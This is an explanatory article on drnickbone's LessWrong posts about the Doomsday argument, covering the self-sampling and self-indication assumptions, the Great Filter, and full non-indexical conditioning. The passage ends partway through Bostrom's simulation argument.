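# drnickbone on the Doomsday argument, the self-indication assumption and the simulation argument

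## The Doomsday argument and drnickbone's count of observations

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time. Its most disputed product is the Doomsday argument, according to which our early position among all humans makes a short human future more probable than we would otherwise think. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter had the idea first, the philosopher John Leslie was the first to state it clearly in print, in 1989, and the physicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Most people who encounter the argument think it must be wrong, but they disagree about where the error is.

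drnickbone is the pseudonym of a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. The account's posts begin in early 2012 with two on anthropic reasoning. Later ones include a note on an IBM brain simulation and several pieces on decision theory, among them *Problematic Problems for TDT*, on cases where timeless decision theory, one of the forum's own theories of rational choice, does badly. After some years away drnickbone returned in 2026 with *AI Co-operation and AI Alignment*, a post on whether reciprocal co-operation between humans and AI systems might be easier to achieve than giving those systems human goals.

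### The standard argument

The Doomsday argument borrows its form from drawing balls out of an urn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, imagines two urns, one with ten numbered balls and one with a million. You do not know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. Before the draw, the chance that the left urn was the small one was one half. Number 7 has a chance of 1/10 of coming out of the small urn and 1/1,000,000 of coming out of the large one, so Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

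P(small urn | ball 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999.

Number 7 is a fairly unlikely draw from the small urn too, but the shift depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which here is 100,000 to 1.

The Doomsday argument replaces the balls with people, ordered by birth. A person's position in that order is their birth rank, roughly the 100 billionth for people alive now. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, uses an older figure of 60 billion and compares two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever have lived and that 200 trillion will. If, after considering risks such as asteroids and nuclear war, you give the smaller total a 5 percent probability and the larger 95 percent, the odds start at 5 to 95. Your rank is a thousand times as probable on the smaller total, so the odds become 5,000 to 95, and the probability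 of the smaller total rises to about 98 percent. The result depends on the starting probability, so someone who started at one in a million for the smaller total would finish at about one in a thousand.

Applying the argument about balls to people requires a separate premise, because nobody drew us at random from anything. Bostrom's premise is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from a set of observers called the reference class. The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), which Bostrom develops in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of a 2002 book, applies the same rule to moments of observation, so a person who lives eighty years carries more weight than one who dies in infancy. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Many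 people think SIA cancels the Doomsday argument, but drnickbone disputes this in the second post.

### Seven hundred years or two hundred

drnickbone's first post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), keeps the argument and changes the unit of counting. Start with observers. About 100 billion people have lived before us, and a random human should expect, crudely, as many people after them as before. At 150 million births a year, another 100 billion births take about 700 years.

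drnickbone then counts observations in person-years, relying on the demographer Carl Haub, who put life expectancy at birth at little more than ten years for most of the human past. People born recently can expect to live more than sixty years. Most of those 100 billion people therefore made few observations, and the total so far is only 1 to 2 trillion person-years. Seven billion people add 7 billion person-years every year, so they would match the past total in 140 to 290 years, which drnickbone gives as about 200. If the population climbs to 10 or 14 billion, it would take less time.

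One commenter disliked the extra ingredient. Once lifespans come in, why leave out war deaths, missile defence or research on bioweapons, all of which bear more directly on survival? A reply pointed out that person-years need less information than births do. If P(t) is the population at time t and b(t) the birth rate, then

person-years = ∫ P(t) dt, while births = ∫ b(t) P(t) dt.

The first sum requires only population sizes, while the second also requires birth rates. Birth rates for most of the past are guesswork, so published estimates of our birth rank have ranged from 20 billion to 100 billion.

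Newer estimates support the reply. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, the current version of Haub's work, estimates 117 billion births. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates 66 billion, mostly because its author puts life expectancy in farming societies at about 24 years, while the Bureau's demographers put it at 10 to 12. The two birth counts differ by a factor of 1.8. The totals for person-years, which add up population over time, are closer. The Bureau's benchmarks give about 2.1 trillion and those of Random Lives give 1.8 to 1.9 trillion, a difference of less than a fifth.

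With the lower birth count, switching to observations also changes the forecast less. At 150 million births a year, 66 billion births would take 440 years. The switch then shortens the forecast by about 40 percent, compared with about 70 percent on Haub's figures.

### How wide the estimate is

Two hundred years is a middle value, and the range around it is very wide. A reply in the comments put the 90 percent range at 100 billion to 40 trillion future person-years. These figures follow from treating our position in the total as uniformly random. If A is the number of person-years already lived and f is the fraction of the final total that they make up, the future holds A(1 − f)/f person-years. With 90 percent probability, f lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the future holds between A/19 and 19A person-years. For A = 2 trillion, that is 105 billion to 38 trillion person-years, or 15 to about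 5,400 years at 7 billion people. People have lived roughly 110 billion more person-years since the post appeared, which is already more than the lower bound.

Another commenter suspected that the average forecast might be far beyond the halfway guess, and asked for someone to do the mathematics. The commenter was right, because on the same assumption the chance that the future exceeds x times the past is 1/(1 + x), which falls too slowly as x grows for the mean to be finite.

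The reply that gave the range also included a warning that its bounds are very sensitive to the prior, the probabilities one assigns to different totals before considering one's position. Gott's method, which produces intervals of this kind, leaves out the prior. Bostrom considers this a crucial flaw in his chapter *The Doomsday Argument*. For example, a terrorist who has explosives in the truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to predict how long it will last.

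Assuming that our position among all humans is uniformly distributed amounts to a prior on which the probability of a total N falls off as 1/N. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, begins instead with equal probability for every total from 1 up to 10^100. Learning our birth rank still favours any given small total over any given large one, but there are so many more large totals that we are very probably in the first half of all humans. With Schwarz's birth rank of 50 billion, the chance that we are already past halfway is about 1 in 300, compared with 1 in 2 under the 1/N prior. Both priors allow the same shift towards smaller totals, but only the 1/N prior yields anything like a date two centuries off.

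### Which population histories fit

drnickbone rests more on a pattern than on the date. More than 20 percent of all person-years so far fall after 1900. Suppose that populations of observers generally grow exponentially, peak briefly and collapse. Most observations then happen near the peak, at population sizes in the billions, and ours look ordinary.

A long reply in the comments describes a mechanism. Observers on a typical planet learn to exploit non-renewable resources, their population grows beyond what renewable resources could support, and it crashes when the non-renewable ones run out. The Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey describe this pattern when the prey's growth rate is set to zero. Yeast in a vat of sugar behaves this way, and also poisons itself with alcohol. A gentler decline, in which birth rates fall below death rates everywhere, would also concentrate observations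 at the peak. The reply describes this as implausible as a general rule, since a few sub-populations that kept growing would soon reverse the decline.

According to the same reply, several other histories would also make our observations untypical. Populations might keep growing into space. Most civilizations might collapse while a small minority escapes its planets, and nearly all observations would then belong to the escapees. The reply credits this point to the physicist Ken Olum. Population might also hold at around 10 billion for more than a thousand years, or drop to 1 billion and stay there for more than ten thousand.

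The reply treats these as failures of one kind, but they differ greatly in degree. Ten billion people living for a thousand years make 10 trillion person-years. Added to the 2 trillion already lived, that puts our observations in the first sixth of the total, which is hardly remarkable. Compared with a future that equals the past, the plateau makes our position three times less probable, and modest ordinary evidence for a stable population could outweigh that. A plateau of one billion people for ten thousand years gives the same result. For a future with trillions of trillions of people in space, the factor is enormous. The post's argument therefore works against expansion on that scale, but it provides little evidence about whether humanity lasts two centuries or twenty.

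This reasoning depends on taking all observations as the reference class. When a commenter compared the choice of class to the subjectivity that people criticise in frequentist statistics, drnickbone answered that it was more like the choice of subjective priors in Bayesian theory. drnickbone proposed listing the candidate classes, giving each a prior probability on grounds such as simplicity, doing the same for population models, and applying Bayes' theorem to both together. A simple class with a simple population model would then do well, since the pair predicts what we see.

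When someone asked what a prior on a reference class means, the answer was that it is the probability that one's own observations are typical of that class, and that several classes might fit at once. The procedure is therefore unfinished, because Bayes' theorem divides probability among hypotheses that exclude one another, and these hypotheses can be true together. Typicality is also too easy to achieve, since a class that contains only one's present observation fits it perfectly. The result then depends on how heavily one penalises complexity, and the thread has no rule for that.

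Bostrom's own use of SSSA shows that the result depends on how observer-hours are grouped into classes. In one example, a fair coin toss creates one black-bearded observer on tails, and a black-bearded and a white-bearded observer on heads. Each spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with a light and a mirror. If all these observer-hours form one class, a black beard is seen in one of two observer-hours on tails and one of four on heads, so an observer who sees one should give heads a probability of 1/3. This shift towards fewer observers is a small Doomsday argument. If observers who have seen a black beard form their own class, the observation is certain on either outcome and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. drnickbone knew that Bostrom saw SSSA as a way out of the Doomsday argument, and described the result as a prediction that our class will end soon while other observers carry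 on. In the coin case, however, the narrower class removes the shift towards fewer observers.

### Missing evidence, receding dates and narrow classes

The commenter who asked about war and bioweapons also said that evidence about actual threats should carry more weight than a bare tally, which the reply about person-years does not address. Leslie's and Bostrom's version includes this evidence in the prior, before taking birth rank into account, but does not produce a forecast by itself. Schwarz makes the same objection using an example about bacteria. If all you know about a colony is that it has doubled every hour for days, you should expect it to keep doubling, whatever its position in its own history might suggest. He thinks the combined effect of such evidence is very hard to work out for humanity.

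Another commenter noticed that the predicted end keeps moving away. With a steady population, each year survived adds a year to the predicted time remaining, so the forecast date moves two years later. The reply was that doom recedes "until suddenly it doesn't", and that a higher probability of disaster is a reason to take particular dangers seriously. This seems right, though incomplete. A forecast based on how long something has lasted ought to lengthen as the thing lasts longer, so the moving date doesn't make the argument incoherent.

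Narrower reference classes cause more problems. A commenter proposed counting only people who understand the Doomsday argument, perhaps 10,000 since 1983 and growing exponentially, which implied that doom was about ten years away. That forecast expired around 2022. In an earlier LessWrong thread, *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* (2011), the user Manfred had given the usual answer: "The reference class determines for whom the bell tolls." If the class is people who discuss the argument, the forecast may only be about when the discussion will end. Gwern (2025) applies this humorously in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, using 44 mentions of the argument on LessWrong in 16 years to predict that mentions will stop in 2041.

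A commenter replying to the 2012 proposal went further and asked why discussion of the argument should stop. If humanity survives for centuries, people will return to it now and then, perhaps in courses on misuses of Bayes' theorem, and today's readers will be unusually early among those who consider it. The narrow class is thus more complicated than the class of all observations and worse at predicting our place in it.

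Another commenter held that the reference class must include every possible observer. If the universe holds many non-human observers, a larger human total makes a random observer more likely to be human, and this offsets our low birth rank. Bostrom agrees in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, provided we know what share of civilizations are short-lived. If we do not, our early position is evidence that short-lived civilizations are common. drnickbone's post is already about what typical civilizations do, so the objection does not apply to it as long as we do not know that share.

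### Whether we are a random sample

The longest exchange is about whether we can treat our own moment as a random sample. One commenter wrote that if an alien picked moments of human experience at random after a sudden extinction, most would fall within a lifetime of the end, and the alien could infer something from that. The commenter argued that we did not pick our own moment at random but use it because we have no other. This makes it a convenience sample, so in the commenter's view, methods for random samples do not apply.

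The physicists Hartle and Srednicki had made the same charge in *Are We Typical?* (2007). They call it a "selection fallacy" to suppose that some physical process chose us at random from a class of objects when there is no evidence of such a process. The paper *Noonday Argument* also supports the commenter's point about the alien, that the Doomsday argument can work for an outside observer but fails when we apply it to ourselves.

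The defence in the thread was an example adapted from Bostrom. It involves two models of a universe so vast that every possible observation occurs somewhere in it. The background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 1 kelvin in model A and 3 kelvin in model B. We measure about 3 kelvin. Both models contain observers who measure 3 kelvin, though in A they are a tiny minority misled by freak conditions. If the evidence is only that somebody measures 3 kelvin, it is certain under both models and gives no reason to prefer either. Bostrom's original example, in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, uses 2.7 and 3.1 kelvin, and he concludes that cosmology needs SSA or something much like it.

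The defender then compared the first pair of models with a second. In model 1, most observations occur in civilizations that have spread beyond their home planets. In model 2, most occur in civilizations that are still on their home planets and have lived less than 10 trillion person-years. The defender asked why, if 3 kelvin is evidence for B, our being in such a civilization is not evidence for model 2. The commenter answered that the physicists had made a random observation. The next reply showed that this answer fails, because both models of the radiation could be deterministic and the measurement would still favour B. In Bostrom's account, SSA is a rule for assigning probabilities under uncertainty and does not require that a random process placed us in history.

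Another argument in the thread was that if everyone in a class predicts about as many future observations as past ones, most will be roughly right most of the time. This is true of the class as a whole, but it is less reassuring for people who know their position, since in any one history everybody with our birth rank is right or wrong together.

The radiation example shows that inference does not require a physical random draw, but the inference could still be valid in one case and not in the other. In the radiation case, model B has vastly more people who measure 3 kelvin, as we do, than model A. The population models can contain equal numbers of observations like ours. Suppose both contain a thousand young civilizations, each with 2 trillion person-years behind it. Model 2 adds about as many again to each civilization and stops, while Model 1 adds a trillion trillion. Observations like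 ours are then about half of the total in Model 2 and two in a trillion in Model 1, but their number is the same in both. Several rules of inference therefore treat the radiation and population cases differently.

| Rule for comparing two models | 1 or 3 kelvin | Expansion or staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone observe this? | No preference | No preference |
| What share of all observations match ours? | Favours 3 kelvin | Favours staying at home |
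| What share match, among observers with our memories up to the measurement? | Favours 3 kelvin | No preference |
| How many observations match ours? | Favours 3 kelvin | No preference, if young civilizations are equally numerous |

Only the second rule gives drnickbone's conclusion, and cosmologists can use the third or fourth instead. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) defends a version of the fourth, which weights each possible universe in proportion to the number of moments of observation it contains in one's own subjective state. The paper also rebuts the selection-fallacy charge, so one can reject that charge without accepting the Doomsday argument's conclusion.

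A defender of the second rule can reply that the third merely relies on the order in which we learned things. Physicists did not know the temperature until they measured it, whereas nobody ever doubted that they lived before the age of star travel. Bostrom answers with a thought experiment about someone who has forgotten their birth rank and thinks a small and a large total equally likely. On learning that their rank is low, this person would move towards the small total, and it should not matter that the rest of us never forgot ours. The answer depends heavily on the two totals starting out equally likely. The forgetful person already knows that they exist, and a believer in SIA will say that this alone should have tilted them towards the large total before they learned their rank.

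## Whether the self-indication assumption cancels the Doomsday argument

If SIA is right to tilt the forgetful person towards the large total, learning that their birth rank is low merely removes the tilt. Dennis Dieks was the first to discuss this reply, and Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, gives a short proof. If N(a) is the number of people who ever live on hypothesis a, SIA multiplies the prior probability of a by N(a). The chance of having any particular birth rank is 1/N(a), so

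P(a | my birth rank) ∝ 1/N(a) × N(a) × P(a) = P(a).

drnickbone's second post illustrates this with two hypotheses on which humans are the only civilization. On H1 there are 200 billion observers in total, and on H2 there are 200 billion trillion. Whatever odds you give H1 against H2, SIA divides them by a trillion. Finding that you are roughly the 100 billionth human multiplies them by a trillion again. The odds end where they began, and the only reasons left to expect an early end are ordinary ones such as asteroids and wars.

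The case for SIA depends on how one treats people who might have existed but don't. In an example that Olum discusses, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would give heads a probability of 0.99, while Olum stays at one half. He compares two experiments with a large pool of volunteers. In the first, the experimenter draws ten or a thousand of them at random, so being drawn favours tails by 100 to 1, and your low room number cancels that. In the second, she promised you a place either way, so only the room number is informative, and 0.99 is correct. Olum thinks existence resembles the random draw, because nobody guaranteed us a place. At most ten people could have been guaranteed a place whichever way the coin landed, so on tails the other 990 could not reason as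 if they had been.

### From one civilization to infinitely many

drnickbone accepts SIA for the sake of argument and asks what else it does to one's beliefs. H1 and H2 are not the only hypotheses. On H3, the world contains infinitely many civilizations and infinitely many observers. Since SIA weights each hypothesis by its number of observers, H3 overwhelms every finite hypothesis, provided its prior probability is not zero.

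This is an extreme form of a well-known objection to SIA. Bostrom imagines physicists who cannot decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times more observers. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother with an experiment to settle the question, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more probable. Carlsmith prefers SIA to SSA in his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), but accepts that the best version of SIA probably makes one certain that the universe is infinite. He considers this a real problem, since cosmologists still take a finite universe seriously. He adds that SSA has the opposite fault, because it makes observers who have narrowed down their position to some finite group certain that the world is not infinite.

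A believer in SIA is left to choose between infinite worlds, and drnickbone describes two. On H3.1 the average civilization has 200 billion observers, and on H3.2 it has 200 billion trillion. drnickbone takes SIA to favor neither, since both contain infinitely many observers. But a birth rank of 100 billion is still about a trillion times more probable on H3.1, so the Doomsday shift returns and SIA no longer cancels it.

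The conclusion is also harsher than before, because it applies to every civilization. Suppose a civilization that stays on its home planet has n observers, and one that expands into space has R_e times as many. If a fraction p_e of civilizations expand, the average number of observers is

n(1 − p_e) + n R_e p_e ≈ n(1 + p_e R_e).

The average can stay anywhere near n only if p_e R_e is not much more than 1, which gives drnickbone's bound p_e < 1/R_e. drnickbone considers an R_e above a trillion about right and one above 10^24 plausible. The chance that a civilization expands would then be below 10^-12 or even below 10^-24, and drnickbone writes of a "Universal Doom" that stops practically all civilizations from expanding.

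By comparison, the ordinary Doomsday argument seems to require less if the world is finite. drnickbone's H4 has 1,000 civilizations, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of expanding. The probability that none expands is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905, so the post's figure of 90 percent is correct. If none expands, every observer lives on a home planet and our position is unremarkable.

The difference disappears, however, for our own prospects. In most of the remaining cases one civilization expands, and if R_e is a trillion, only about a billionth of all observers live at the home-planet stage. Someone at that stage who applies SSA to H4 must therefore reduce the chance that any civilization expands from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion. Ours is only one of the 1,000 that might expand, so our chance falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 trillion. That is below the 10^-12 that drnickbone regards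 as the burden of believing in SIA. You can keep the 1 in 10,000 only if you stop treating yourself as a random observer, and the Doomsday argument depends on that assumption.

### Counting observers by volume

The weak step is giving H3.1 and H3.2 equal weight. Both worlds have infinitely many observers, so dividing one total by the other gives no answer, and that does not justify equal weights. Birth rank has the same problem, because the share of observers with a rank like ours is also infinity divided by infinity. The post handles that case by taking a limit, which is also how it defines the average size of a civilization, but it does not take a limit when it applies SIA.

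The cancellation would work again if the two worlds were compared by counting the observers in a large region of space and letting the region grow. If civilizations are equally dense in both worlds, the region always contains about a trillion times more observers on H3.2. SIA then favours H3.2 by a factor of a trillion, and updating on birth rank cancels that factor. Without the limit, SIA does not distinguish between infinite worlds, so anyone who then updates on birth rank is relying on SSA alone, and the Doomsday argument returns.

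The general result is simple. Let d be the number of civilizations per unit of volume, m their average number of observers, and s the share of them that reach our birth rank. SIA weights a world by the density of observers, dm. Each civilization that reaches our birth rank has exactly one person with it, so a fraction s/m of all observers have that rank. Multiplying the two gives

dm × s/m = ds,

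which is the density of civilizations that get as far as ours. Their average size, including everything that happens after our stage, has dropped out.

Using densities also causes problems. Carlsmith points out that the limit may not exist, that it is hard to define in relativistic space-time, and that moving the same people closer together would change one's beliefs about which world one is in. Similar objections apply to the limiting fractions that SSA needs in an infinite world, so these objections do not justify allowing the limit for birth rank but refusing it for SIA.

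drnickbone describes this way of counting later in the thread, during an exchange about bets. The proposal there is to count only what happens within a fixed number of Hubble volumes, regions about the size of the observable universe, and then let that number grow. drnickbone reports having believed until recently that SIA, applied like this, favours H3.2 at first and returns to even odds once one knows one's rank. By that point drnickbone no longer relied on the indifference between infinite worlds to get a Doomsday shift. The reason had become the Great Filter.

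### The Great Filter version

The Great Filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that a given star system produces a civilization that spreads through space. There must be one, since we see no such civilizations. It may be early, acting before our stage of development (for instance, if life hardly ever begins), or late, in which case we have yet to face it. Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA favours a late filter.

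An example in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* shows why. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth, and you exist if there is life on Earth. If the filter is early, only one planet has life, and if it is late, all four do. Your probability of existing is then 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one. If you began with even odds, you should now give the late filter a probability of 80 percent.

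That post's author had first objected that the number of other civilizations should be irrelevant. What we know about Earth, including its geography and history, identifies a single planet, so every hypothesis that includes us contains one copy of us in this part of the universe. The author withdrew the objection after seeing that it compared only worlds in which we already exist. An early filter makes it less probable that Earth has any people.

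The economist Robin Hanson explained Grace's argument in *Very Bad News*. He had long relied on SIA to block the ordinary Doomsday argument, and he now drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival.

Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* why SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday argument but strengthens the filter version. In the ordinary version, every hypothesis has one person with your birth rank, and only the number of other people varies. SSA divides each hypothesis's weight by the total number of people and SIA multiplies it by the same number, so the two cancel. In the filter version, the number of people at our stage varies too. SSA already favours worlds in which they make up a larger share, and SIA favours the same worlds again because they contain more people. The formula above gives the same result, since average size drops out of ds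 but the density of civilizations at our stage remains.

The effect can be very large. Take a galaxy of 100 billion stars and two hypotheses that both fit a silent sky. On the first, civilizations reach our stage once per 100 billion stars, so the galaxy has one, and half of such civilizations expand. On the second, they reach it once per thousand stars, so the galaxy has 100 million, and one in a billion expands. SIA therefore favours the second by 100 million to 1. Whether you should accept the second still depends on your prior. If you gave less than a one in 100 million chance that practically every civilization fails to expand, you could apply SIA and still expect a good chance of expanding.

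Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at first accepted Grace's argument but later argued against it in *SIA won't doom you*. He described four equally probable worlds, two with early filters and two with late ones. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. SIA raises the probability of the world with more such civilizations to 1/3 and lowers that of the other to 1/6, so the probability of a late filter stays at one half. With other priors, SIA could make an early filter more probable.

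Grace replied that Armstrong's result came from pairing large early-filter worlds with small late-filter ones. For worlds of any given size, SIA favours the late filter. Grace's argument seems better, because there is no obvious reason for a universe to be larger if its filter comes early. A later commenter made the same point. Armstrong agreed that SIA probably favours late filters overall, but he expected the effect to be minor and did not think anyone had proved it.

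He also described a universe with no filter, in which life everywhere takes billions of years to develop and the galaxy has only just filled with civilizations at our level. SIA raises the probability of that universe too. Another commenter found this explanation rather desperate, since it requires civilizations to have become common at almost exactly our time. If they were already common a million years ago, some of them should have reached us.

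A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the late-filter argument concerns a failure to build a galactic civilization, which need not involve extinction. Two replies explained why this distinction may not help much. A species confined to one planet for a hundred million years would have many chances to die out, and even if only a small minority wanted to expand, that minority would eventually do so. The filter version still gives no date, whereas drnickbone's first post had a figure of two centuries.

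Grace's argument also works differently from the ordinary Doomsday argument when our survival depends on a single chance event. Suppose a fair coin, tossed tomorrow, decides whether humanity ends or goes on to have trillions of times more people. SSA makes us nearly certain that humanity will end. SIA leaves the probability at one half, because both outcomes contain the same people up to tomorrow. Grace's argument is an inference from other civilizations to ourselves. If many reached our stage and none spread, whatever stopped them will probably stop us, but this doesn't make a danger unique to us more probable.

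*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* also uses SIA to argue that the filter need not be behind us, even if evidence shows that life hardly ever starts. Universes in which life travels between stars contain more observers, so we should expect to be in one of those. Many planets in our galaxy would then have life, and either the filter lies ahead or other civilizations are hiding nearby.

### Attempts to avoid both arguments

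The commenter who found Armstrong's universe a desperate way out also noticed a complication, and linked to drnickbone's second post. If SIA counts all infinite worlds equally, it no longer favours worlds where civilizations are common, so Grace's argument no longer applies but the usual Doomsday shift returns. If SIA compares densities instead, Grace's argument applies and SIA cancels the Doomsday shift. A believer in SIA therefore faces only one of the two arguments.

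Adelstein (2024) tries to escape both in the most confident recent defence of SIA, *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*). He argues that only SIA avoids absurd predictions. In one case, a machine will guarantee humanity an unimaginably long future unless the next 100 hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. Anyone who accepts the Doomsday argument should expect the royal flushes, but SIA exactly cancels the argument's shift towards a short future. Adelstein admits that SIA favours the world with the later filter when two worlds are otherwise identical, but he denies that this dooms us. He argues that SIA supports an infinite population, and that an infinite world has the same number of people whether its filter is early or late.

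The two halves of this defence use different ways of counting. The exact cancellation compares how many people each hypothesis contains, while the answer to Grace treats all infinite totals as equal. If they are equal, SIA cannot offset birth rank in an infinite world, as drnickbone complained. Adelstein could refuse to use birth rank there too, and compare only the number of people in exactly our situation, which is infinite on every hypothesis. But then ordinary evidence could not favour one hypothesis over another. In an example from Carlsmith, God makes an infinite line of people. On heads one in a million wears a red jacket, and on tails everyone does. If your jacket is red, tails should be far more probable, yet the number of people in red is infinite either way. The same problem would arise for the 3 kelvin measurement. We need some kind of proportion or density to learn anything in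 such a world, and once we allow densities, Grace's argument applies.

A commenter on drnickbone's post proposed a way to remove the infinities. A hypothetical computer would run every possible universe in parallel and give each one computing time in proportion to its prior probability. The commenter would then weight each universe by its prior multiplied by the share of its computing time spent on observers. That share cannot exceed 1, so an infinite universe cannot outweigh the others merely by being infinite.

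drnickbone objected at first that the finite universes would all finish, after which the computer would run only the large ones for ever. Almost all simulated observers would then still be in large universes. The commenter's remedy was to restart any universe that ends. A universe that holds 1,000 people for 1,000 years and then starts again would have the same weight as one in which a new thousand people replace the old every 1,000 years without end. drnickbone accepted the measure for the sake of discussion, though it seemed odd that a universe which stops should count for more than an identical one followed by endless empty space.

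The measure's implications for doom depend on how the computer spends its time. If each region of space takes about the same computing time, the measure favours universes packed with civilizations, and these civilizations must mostly fail to expand, as in Grace's argument. drnickbone suggested that the computer might instead simulate empty space quickly and brains far more slowly. Observers could then take up most of the computing time even if they were rare. That removes the preference for crowded universes, but also most of the preference for large populations that cancelled the Doomsday argument. To offset a trillionfold shift from birth rank, observers' share of computing time would have to be a trillion times larger on H2 than on H1, which is impossible if their share on H1 is more than a trillionth.

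All these versions of the filter argument assume that observers with experiences like ours live on young planets. Some could instead be simulations run by a civilization that has already expanded, and a late filter would reduce the number of these simulated observers. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a later statistical model of how civilizations spread, includes them, and SIA then no longer implies doom.

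## Full non-indexical conditioning and the simulation argument

A commenter on drnickbone's second post suggested avoiding the Doomsday argument by replacing both SSA and SIA with full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), a rule devised by the statistician Radford Neal. drnickbone raised three objections, the last being that following FNC would lead us to believe we live in a simulation. drnickbone's LessWrong profile lists no post on the simulation argument, so comments like this one are the only evidence of drnickbone's views on it.

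### Updating on every memory

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recommends updating on everything you remember, however trivial. The evidence is that someone in the universe has exactly those memories, but not the "indexical" fact that this someone is you. Neal rejects SSA because its answers depend on the reference class. He thinks the choice of class reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, and should not change beliefs about facts.

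One of his examples is an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally probable. The subjects sit in separate rooms and each toss a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as probable as one. Neal thinks the right factor is 20, since the experimenter was 20 times as likely to recruit you for the larger group. Seven is too small because somebody in a large group will probably get any given sequence of three tosses. Your full memories are much more detailed, so the probability that somebody has them is very low in a group of any size, and it grows in proportion to the number of people.

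In general, if each of n people has a probability q of having exactly your memories, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ nq,

as long as nq is far below 1. FNC therefore gives the same results as SSA and SIA together, and without a reference class. The Doomsday shift disappears because people born centuries from now will not remember living today. However many of them there are, they do not affect the probability that someone has your memories.

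drnickbone's first objection concerns universes so large that nq is no longer small. Somebody in them almost certainly has your memories, whatever else is true, and a lifetime of memories is then as uninformative as three coin tosses. FNC could not tell a universe with 1 kelvin background radiation from one with 3 kelvin, because both would contain someone with our measurements. Neal's solution is to consider only universes that are unlikely to contain two people with the same memories, though he discusses infinite universes separately.

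drnickbone replied that this amounts to giving larger universes a prior probability of zero. Almost any other value would let them win. drnickbone cites Neal's suggestion that a person's memories hold 10^11 bits, which makes q about 1 in 10^(30 billion). A universe large enough to make your memories certain gains an advantage of nearly that size over a universe like the one we can observe.

The commenter thought the restriction was justified because there does not seem to be enough matter for an infinite universe. drnickbone was willing to conclude from evidence that the universe is finite, but not to assume it in advance. drnickbone's position seems better, because under FNC such evidence cannot count against a universe in which somebody is certain to observe it. Such a universe is also a serious possibility. Bostrom (2025) says in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that our world may well be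 large enough for every possible human observation to occur somewhere.

### A crowded universe and an empty sky

The second objection applies to finite universes. Among universes of a given size, FNC favours those in which nearly every suitable star produces a civilization, which leads back to the Great Filter version of the Doomsday argument. drnickbone again arrives at a chance of expansion below 10^-12 or even 10^-24. Neal accepts a mild form of the conclusion. He is somewhat pessimistic about our future, but less so than the Doomsday argument would make him, and he attributes his pessimism to the absence of extraterrestrials, not to anthropic reasoning.

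The commenter objected to calling this a Doomsday argument, because the filter may be behind us, and even a filter ahead of us would not indicate when a catastrophe would happen. drnickbone did not want to argue about definitions, but noted that Neal himself mentions a "doomsday" aspect.

The commenter is right about the date, but FNC is not neutral about where the filter is, so someone who adopts it cannot remain as undecided about that as the commenter was. Xu shows why with an example in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. A star has some chance of producing a civilization at our stage, and that civilization has some chance of expanding. Suppose the two chances multiply to 10^-10, to fit an empty sky, and the first could be anywhere from 10^-10 to 1, with each order of magnitude equally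 probable. The range from 0.1 to 1 then starts with a probability of 10 percent, which rises to about 90 percent after weighting by the number of civilizations at our stage. Xu adds that the very highest values would put civilizations close to us, which observation rules out, so the real peak is somewhat lower. He uses SIA, but FNC gives the same weights here.

drnickbone added the third objection after rereading the thread. FNC gives even more weight to universes that expanding civilizations have filled with observers. If we live in one of those, something is deceiving us about how empty it is, and we are probably in a simulation or an experiment. A rule against visiting our solar system would not explain what we see, since there should still be radio signals and large-scale engineering around nearby stars. drnickbone called all this "pretty devastating to FNC".

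In a footnote, Xu points out that Neal's approach undermines itself. It requires that nobody else has your exact memories, yet it strongly predicts that many others do. A civilization with enough computing power could simulate the same person again and again, so Neal's restriction would exclude the universes that his rule favours most. This is a stronger objection than the strangeness of living in a simulation, because a well-known argument for taking that possibility seriously uses neither FNC nor SIA.

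### Simulations as an answer to the Great Filter

Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with the technology to run detailed simulations of its ancestors.
2. Posthuman civilizations almost never run a significant number of such simulations.
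3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

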